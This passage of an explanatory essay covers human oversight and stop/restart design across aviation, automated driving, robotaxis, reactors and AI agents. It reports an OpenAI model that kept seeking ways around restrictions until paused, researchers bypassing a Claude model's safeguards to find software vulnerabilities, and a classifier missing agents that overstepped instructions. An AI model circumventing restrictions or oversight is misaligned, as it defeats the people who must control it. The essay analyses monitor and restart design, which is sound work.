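The original fault lasted no more than about a minute on any of the three speed displays, although the stall later made the readings invalid again. The crew had a procedure for lost airspeed, based on setting the aircraft's pitch and thrust, but neither copilot called for it.

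BEA's findings cover the aircraft as well as the people in it.

| What the crew had to do | Difficulties in the aircraft's design | Difficulties with the crew and their training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the loss of airspeed | No message clearly identified the disagreement between the speeds | They noticed the loss but did not link it to the procedure, which they had never practised at high altitude |
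| Keep the aircraft level | Guidance bars on the display vanished and returned, at times suggesting a climb | The flying copilot made large, abrupt movements; neither had trained in manual flying at high altitude |
| Recognize the stall | The warning was a sound, with no display to confirm it | Nobody mentioned the warning; pilots rarely meet a stall after their initial training |
| Work together | An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning | The captain had not clearly named a deputy, and the copilots did not share their intentions |

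The stall warning was particularly misleading because the software treated a missing reading as a good one. Below 60 knots, the computers rejected the measurement the warning depended on, so the warning stopped as the stall deepened. When the flying copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The accident cannot be blamed on the crew alone, although a copilot held the nose up through almost a minute of stall warnings. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the lost-airspeed procedure and had often doubted the stall warning. It concluded that the warning's design, combined with airlines' stall training, did not reliably produce the response the aircraft's safety case assumed. Two qualified pilots were available and noticed the disconnection at once, but they did not understand the situation, lacked practice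 in the skill it demanded, and had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally.

### How long a driver needs

A driver may have even less time. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, a standard for approving cars, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control the speed while the driver does something else. When the driver must take over, the system issues a *transition demand*. If she does not respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may start immediately. UNECE also requires the car to suspend anything unrelated to driving on its own screens as soon as it issues the demand, but the car can't do this on the driver's phone.

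Ten seconds seems ample compared with the usual measurements. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the alert, or the event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

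The highest figure came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They had little reason to hurry, so the figure is poor evidence of how fast they could have reacted. Other differences matter more for safety. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, and closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested closed eyes.

Designing for the mean would be a mistake because many drivers are slower. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds can't be used to calculate how many, because it measures variation between group averages, and individuals vary more. Suppose individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A fleet that issues 10,000 transition demands a day would get these results.

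| Warning | Drivers who respond too late, per day |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 3,800 |
| 7 seconds | 450 |
| 10 seconds | 110 |
| 16 seconds | 10 |

A designer therefore has to choose an acceptable share of late responses and work back to the warning time. Small experiments reveal little about the slowest drivers. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, and a sample of 20 has an 82 percent chance of including nobody from the slowest 1 percent. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, write that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well. A driver who brakes hard after 2 seconds has a short takeover time even if she should have steered.

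The regulation is safer than a 10-second warning alone because the car stops if nobody responds. With about 110 drivers responding late each day, that many cars would stop in traffic, which is dangerous but less so than driving on with nobody in control.

### Remote help for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so companies employ people at remote centres. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an agent, who can look through its cameras and suggest a lane or a path. In Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says that its agents do not steer the cars or watch them continuously, that advice takes seconds on average, and that the car may reject it. Tesla's remote staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles (16 km) an hour, according to a company letter quoted in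 Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

These details come from questions that Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts put to seven companies in February 2026. His office published its report on 31 March (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

- **Staffing.** Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).
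- **Location.** Waymo alone uses agents overseas. About half are in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The team that handles collisions is in the United States.
- **Qualifications.** Requirements vary widely between companies. Waymo's agents need a car or van licence and undergo checks of their driving and criminal records and random drug tests, a spokesperson said in Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.
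- **Frequency.** The companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Tesla called the figure a trade secret.

In his letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Senator Edward J. Markey accepts that remote agents are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. The companies also have different standards for connection delay, which matters more when an agent drives a car directly than when she responds to a query from the car. But the most serious gap is the missing data on how often remote agents are used, because without it nobody outside a company can tell whether 70 agents are enough.

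Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time. Requests then arrive at 50 a minute and keep 25 agents busy on average. If the requests are independent, more than 40 agents are busy only about 0.2 percent of the time, so cars almost never wait.

Then a power cut darkens the traffic lights in a city where 1,000 of the cars are driving, as in San Francisco in December 2025. Each car reaches a dark junction after 2 minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. To answer without delay, the company would need 200 agents:

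1,000 cars ÷ 2.5 minutes per cycle × 0.5 minutes per answer = 200.

The service's 70 agents can give 140 answers a minute, even if they ignore every other city. With 1,000 cars to serve, each car gets an answer only every 7.1 minutes. It spends 2 of those minutes driving, half a minute with an agent and about 4.6 minutes waiting. At any moment about 650 cars are stopped in the queue, although an hour earlier the service had nearly three times the staff it needed.

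Hiring 130 more agents for a rare event would be expensive. But the question is much the same for every car, so one agent could answer it for the whole city. A wrong answer would then affect 1,000 cars at once, which would justify having a second agent check the answer.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write software may ask one person for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93 percent and calls the problem "approval fatigue".

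A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped looking. If only 1 command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

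Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would make the effect of volume look larger than it is. Even so, the testers' catch rate was 13.6 percent, so careful project owners could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss many.

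Users have also avoided the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that setting or turned off approval requests for shell commands. Like the owners of the MiniMed 670G insulin pump, they gave up a safety feature that interrupted them too often.

These results affect when a check is worthwhile for the refund agent. If an employee catches every mistake, a $4 check on a $200 refund is worth its cost once the chance of error exceeds 2 percent. That threshold would rise to almost 15 percent if she caught only 13.6 percent of mistakes, and to 40 percent if she caught 5 percent. A shop that sends her more cases can therefore reduce the value of each check.

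### Practice, earlier warning and fewer requests

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. BEA also recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. Practice seems to help. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took control about 1 second sooner the second time than the first, though a second attempt in the same experiment is weak evidence about an emergency months later. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. At the shop, employees could each decide ten refunds a day before seeing the agent's drafts. This would keep them in practice and give the monitor some correct answers to compare with the agent's.

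Planting false errors to keep people alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was deliberately made to fail more often. The shop could reduce that risk by telling staff immediately afterwards which drafts were tests.

Warnings can also improve. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound than to a purely visual alert, though few studies were available for the comparison. They estimated that having any alert at all saves 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the average takeover time, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a 64.7 percent reduction, so the benefit is uncertain. Gaining minutes instead of seconds requires a monitor that detects trouble earlier. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a growing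 fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large, so she wanted the automation to report unusual corrections while it could still compensate. However, earlier alarms will include more false ones.

Some processes can fail within seconds, too quickly for any warning to be early enough. For these, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she preferred to automate it. The refund agent can follow that advice by holding large payments overnight. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but its automation might hold a safe pitch and thrust for the first minute while the crew work out what has happened.

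The remaining remedy is to ask people less often. Claude Code's auto mode sends risky actions to a classifier and returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

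A filter can increase the number of errors a reviewer catches, even though the reviewer no longer sees all of them. Suppose the agent drafts 300 refunds a day and 12 are wrong. An employee who reviews all 300 and catches 5 percent of the errors stops 0.6 wrong refunds a day. If she instead reviews only 40 drafts selected by a filter, which include 9 of the errors, and catches 17 percent of those errors, she stops about 1.5 a day.

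People also seem to look harder at a request that includes an explanation. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3 percent of requests to run single actions. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but the users were reading the plans. "Approve $340 refund?" gives the shop's employee nothing to check. If the request adds that the customer returned the goods on day 45 and that the agent consulted a policy allowing 60 days, she can see that the agent has the wrong document.

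## Who may stop a system and who may restart it

Safety-critical industries commonly let many people stop a system but only a few restart it. Any worker on an assembly line may be able to press the emergency stop, for example, while a supervisor decides when the line runs again. This is because a needless stop usually wastes only time, whereas a mistaken restart brings back the hazard that caused the stop. People may also have to stop a system within seconds, but they usually have time to think about a restart.

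Suppose five employees see the refund agent's work, and each has a 40 percent chance of noticing a serious fault on its first day. If any of them may stop the agent, there is a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that someone will do so that day. If two people must approve a restart, and each would wrongly approve an unrepaired agent 20 percent of the time, both would do so only 4 percent of the time. These figures assume that people judge independently. Letting any of the five stop the agent also causes needless stops, about nine a year if each employee stops a healthy agent on 1 day in 200.

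### Restarting a reactor

On 22 February 1983, unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up when low water in a steam generator triggered the automatic shutdown signal. Two circuit breakers should have opened and cut the power that holds up the control rods, but neither did. An operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure, and the plant restarted. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and an operator shut the reactor down about 30 seconds after the signal. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the owner discovered the first failure on 26 February, when staff re-examined a computer printout in response to questions from the NRC.

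That July the NRC wrote to all plant owners about the lessons of Salem. Its letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), covers procedures for making sure that staff fully understand the cause of an unplanned shutdown before they restart. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* lists what a review team should establish first:

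1. The team has determined the root cause and the sequence of events.
2. Staff have taken near-term action to correct the cause.
3. The main safety systems responded within their specified limits.
4. The review has not uncovered a new safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

The third condition would have exposed Salem's problem on 22 February, because the printout contained the evidence that the breakers had stayed shut.

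The protection system or an operator at the control board can stop a reactor alone, but a restart involves more people. Under the NRC's guidelines, the leader of the review team holds or has held a senior operator's licence, and a second member has engineering training. If either objects, the plant stays shut until a separate committee has reviewed the trip. At Salem, the operations manager then made the final decision. Sometimes the NRC must also agree. GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, reported in 1997 that the Millstone, Salem and Cooper plants had shut down over regulatory violations or safety concerns and could not restart without the NRC's approval.

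The guidelines do not forbid a restart when the cause remains unknown, since the committee can review such a case. A petitioner asked the NRC to require plants to find the cause first. Public Service Company of Colorado (1986), a utility, objected that the NRC and plant owners had already taken adequate action. The stricter rule could also be hard to satisfy. At Salem, for example, investigators found dust, wear and poor lubrication in the devices that open the breakers, but no single main cause, and staff could not make the devices fail again after lubricating most of them. The NRC instead accepted new devices, which the manufacturer tested 25 times and the plant tested ten more times after installation. It also required operator training and left a longer testing programme until after the restart.

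A careful restart is expensive. If a plant earns $50,000 an hour, a 12-hour review costs $600,000. If restarting without a review has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $20 billion accident, the expected loss is $2 million, and the review is worth its cost if it removes at least 30 percent of that risk.

Slow restarts can also discourage people from stopping a system. Keeping the refund agent in the read-only state costs the shop $800 a day, and leaving a serious fault alone could cost $30,000. If a restart takes 3 hours, a stop costs $100 and is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds 0.33 percent. If it takes 3 days, the cost is $2,400 and the threshold rises to 8 percent. An employee who sees a 5 percent chance of a fault should stop the agent in the first case but not in the second, so a shop that wants employees to stop the agent early needs quick reviews.

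### Two thresholds instead of one

Software can lift a minor restriction by itself, but it needs a different rule for lifting the restriction than for imposing it. Suppose staff check 100 of the refund agent's decisions every hour, and the monitor restricts the agent when the error rate reaches 5 percent. With a single threshold, the agent returns to normal as soon as the rate falls below 5 percent. *Hysteresis* means requiring a better reading to return to normal operation than to stay in it, in this case an error rate below 2 percent.

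| Hour | Error rate | One threshold, at 5% | Trip at 5%, return below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 5.3% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 3 | 4.7% | Normal | Restricted |
| 4 | 5.4% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 5 | 4.8% | Normal | Restricted |
| 6 | 5.2% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 7 | 3.1% | Normal | Restricted |
| 8 | 1.6% | Normal | Normal |

The readings are averages over several hours' checks, so they are not whole numbers. The agent changes state six times in eight hours with the single threshold and twice with the pair. Between 2 and 5 percent, the agent stays in its current state, so the monitor has to track that state as well as the latest reading.

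Chance alone can cause this switching. If the agent's true error rate stays at 5 percent, a fresh hourly sample of 100 will contain 5 or more errors 56 percent of the time. With a single threshold, the agent would then change state about 12 times a day, and staff would repeatedly have to find out which refunds they were supposed to approve. The second threshold reduces this to fewer than two changes a day.

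The return threshold must suit the agent's ordinary performance. An agent that normally errs on 1 percent of decisions has a measured error rate below 2 percent in 74 percent of hours, so it leaves the restricted state quickly. An agent that normally errs on 3 percent measures below 2 percent in only 19 percent of hours, so it would spend much of its time restricted even when its performance had not worsened.

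### Minimum times and latches

Even with two thresholds, an unreliable agent can return to service by luck. If its true error rate is 5 percent, its measured error rate will fall below 2 percent in 3.7 percent of hours, which gives it a 60 percent chance of returning within a day. Requiring three readings below 2 percent in a row almost eliminates such returns, but it also makes a healthy agent wait about 6 hours on average instead of less than 2.

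A *minimum time in state* keeps the agent restricted for a fixed period regardless of the readings. With a minimum of 4 hours, the agent can trip at most six times a day. The designer should apply the minimum only to the restricted state, because an agent that has just returned to normal must be able to trip again immediately.

The monitor also has to measure the agent's own reliability, which it can do by counting errors in the agent's drafts before an employee corrects them. In the restricted state, an employee corrects some of the agent's larger refunds, so fewer wrong payments go out even if the agent is as unreliable as before. If the monitor counted wrong payments instead, that drop could end the restriction even though the agent hadn't improved.

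Some faults disappear from the readings although nobody has repaired them. An intruder who has changed the payment account, for example, may stop for the night. These faults require a latch, which keeps the system from returning to normal operation until a person releases it. If nobody is on duty, a healthy system may then wait for hours. A common compromise is to allow automatic returns after minor trips and latch the system after, say, the third trip in a day. Neural Simplex, whose main controller resumes automatically, needs no latch for ordinary switches because a verified backup is always ready to take over.

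### Letting a few requests through first

A halted system produces no outputs, so its monitor has no error rate to read. The software *circuit breaker*, which Michael Nygard popularized in his book *Release It!* (2007), solves this by trying a few requests. It sits between a program and a service that the program calls, and has three states:

- **Closed.** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures. If there are too many, it opens.
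- **Open.** The breaker refuses every request immediately. After a set time, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open.** A few trial requests pass through. If they succeed, the breaker closes, and if they fail, it opens again.

"Closed" here means that requests get through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit. The trial also protects the recovering service from a sudden rush of requests, like the one that overloaded Google's database in June 2025.

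A few trial requests can reveal that a database is still down, because every request will fail, but they are much less useful for detecting a modest error rate. If the refund agent gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong, ten trial decisions will all be right 60 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, the shop needs 59 trials, or 149 if the error rate is 2 percent. The shop could have staff check the trial decisions before any money moves, then return the agent to a tenth of its normal traffic, and later to all of it.

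### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The companies and governments that halted AI systems in 2026 mostly had to improvise the conditions for restarting them. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use, the model had sometimes kept looking for ways around a restriction when earlier models would have given up. Its individual steps could look acceptable even when they led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

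OpenAI made several changes before it restored limited access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole series of actions and can pause a session. The user can then continue the work if the pause was a false trip.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

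OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned.

This resembles a reactor restart fairly closely, since OpenAI looked for causes, made changes and tested them. But the company published no rates of false or missed trips, and replaying old failures gives only weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI also decided on the pause, the conditions for restarting and the restart itself. Within a session, the user who wants the work finished is also the person who may release the monitor's latch. That is convenient when the monitor is wrong, but a second reviewer would be safer when a mistake could affect people outside the session.

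After the July changes, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made the company's work on monitoring and containment more urgent. It also attributed the urgency to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

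### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, its less restricted version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to block foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

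The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company complained it had seen no evidence of a broad or universal way past the safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison with other models is directly relevant to how much danger the suspension removed.

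The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the Department of Commerce lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the government made the classifier a formal condition of restoring access.

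The order did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no state between serving everyone and serving no one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could have obeyed the order and kept serving other customers, though those customers would have lost some privacy.

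The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a halt. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a score could also help define when a model may return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

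### China's freeze on robotaxi permits

China's regulators restricted the whole industry after Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026. Three agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and called for safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A freeze on new permits reportedly barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. Existing services could continue, except Baidu's in Wuhan. These details come from unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify them.

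The freeze did not keep every fleet at its existing size. Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026) reported in May that Pony.ai and WeRide had each added hundreds of cars during the year. According to Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*, Pony.ai's fleet grew from 1,446 cars at the end of March to 1,975 at the end of June, an increase of 37 percent. Permits granted before the freeze might explain this growth.

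The freeze began to lift before August, the month often associated with its end. The Straits Times reported on 23 July that some cities were issuing permits again after an industry-wide review finished in late June. Baidu's passenger service in Wuhan returned in August. FintecDaily reports that customers could call cars in outlying districts but not in the busy centre, and that in one district they waited a long time without getting a car. The conditions were more explicit in Dongguan, where, according to The Bamboo Works, Baidu was to resume gradually after safety drills and vehicle inspections.

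Returning first to quieter roads limits the harm if the fault recurs, much as trial requests do. But without a published cause for the outage, outsiders cannot tell whether the return met the NRC's first condition.

Approvals continued into the autumn. Báo Mới reports that in late October Guangzhou allowed the carmaker XPeng to carry test passengers with a safety employee in the driver's seat, and that by the end of November XPeng had carried invited passengers with the driver's seat empty. Each approval in Guangzhou covers only a set area and number of cars. *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that a mandatory national safety standard will take effect on 1 July 2027. WeRide's chief executive has suggested a system modelled on aviation, in which companies with better safety results would face less supervision.

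### Who must be able to stop a system

Several laws require organizations to be able to stop an automated system. The EU AI Act imposes such duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

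| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | A person must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk systems | The system must resist errors and faults; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | They must monitor the system, and suspend its use and report it if they have reason to think it presents a risk | Postponed |
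| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | They must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately | Binding |
| CISA and partners' guidance, December 2025 | Operators of industrial equipment | They should keep people involved in decisions and build in failsafe mechanisms | Voluntary |

None of these imposes a general duty to fail closed. Article 14 requires a means of halting the system but doesn't specify what the system should do when a monitor breaks or a reading goes missing. Its reference to a safe state is closer to fail-safe than fail-closed design, since which state is safe depends on the system. Article 26 goes further because it can require an organization to stop using a system, though only after someone has recognized the risk. Refund handling is not among the Act's listed uses, so the shop would probably have none of these duties.

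The trading regulation comes closest to requiring automatic blocks. Besides the "kill functionality" in Article 12, Article 15 requires firms to block orders that breach limits on price, value or volume. It also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches that limit, the system must latch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. However, these blocks respond to a breached limit, not to missing information in general. The kill function can also leave a task half finished, because it cancels waiting orders but the firm keeps whatever it has already bought and may lose money on it.

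The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries advise in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that AI should fail without disrupting critical operations. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps in a waterworks. There, following the advice could mean switching off the AI or blocking its commands while conventional controls keep the pumps running. Stopping the flow of water may conflict with the advice.

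### Automatic or human authority to stop

An automatic trip is faster than a person, who may hesitate. At Salem, the operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant before shutting it down. On 25 February they neither understood nor trusted the indicators showing that a shutdown was required, and they took about half an hour to realize that the protection system had failed. During the earlier event, an operator told to shut the reactor down pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back.

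Yet those operators stopped the reactor both times, after the automatic system had failed. The plant needed both manual and automatic shutdown, and it needed someone to check each separately, because on 22 February the manual shutdown hid the failure of the automatic one. An AI company could make the same mistake if an employee halted an agent just as its monitor should have tripped, and nobody checked whether the monitor had tripped.

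People who can stop a system also face pressure to keep it running, because the company pays for a stop while much of the harm from carrying on may fall on others. Suppose a halt would cost a company $50,000, and an uncorrected fault would do $2 million of damage, of which the company would have to pay $200,000. A company that counts only its own losses would halt when the chance of a fault exceeds 25 percent, even though it should halt above 2.5 percent if everyone's losses count.

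The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, tries to counter this pressure by requiring plants to put safety ahead of production demands and schedules. It also encourages a "no blame" culture. Such a policy is hard to test from outside, but a company can at least avoid punishing an employee who stops a system when it turns out there was no need. Regulators face pressure too. The Straits Times took the return of robotaxi permits as a sign that China's government was again prioritizing advanced technology as it competes with the United States.

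An automatic trip is partly protected from this pressure because its designer chose the threshold before any particular stop would cost money. But managers can raise the threshold later. OpenAI says it is tuning its new monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. That aim is reasonable, since people abandon systems that interrupt them too often, but managers could also raise a threshold out of impatience. Raising a threshold and restarting a system both restore powers that someone had a reason to take away, so a company should require the same approvals for both.

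Automatic trips suit stops that are urgent and easy to reverse, such as moving the refund agent to read-only. People are more useful when no signal detects the fault, or when the harm from stopping is hard to predict, as with halting every robotaxi in a city. The shop could let the monitor or any employee move the agent to read-only, and let the supervisor on duty halt it completely. To return it to normal, one person would confirm that the fault is gone, and another, whose pay doesn't depend on how many refunds the agent handles, would check a sample of its decisions. If the agent trips at midnight, customers with large claims would wait until morning, when those two people arrive.
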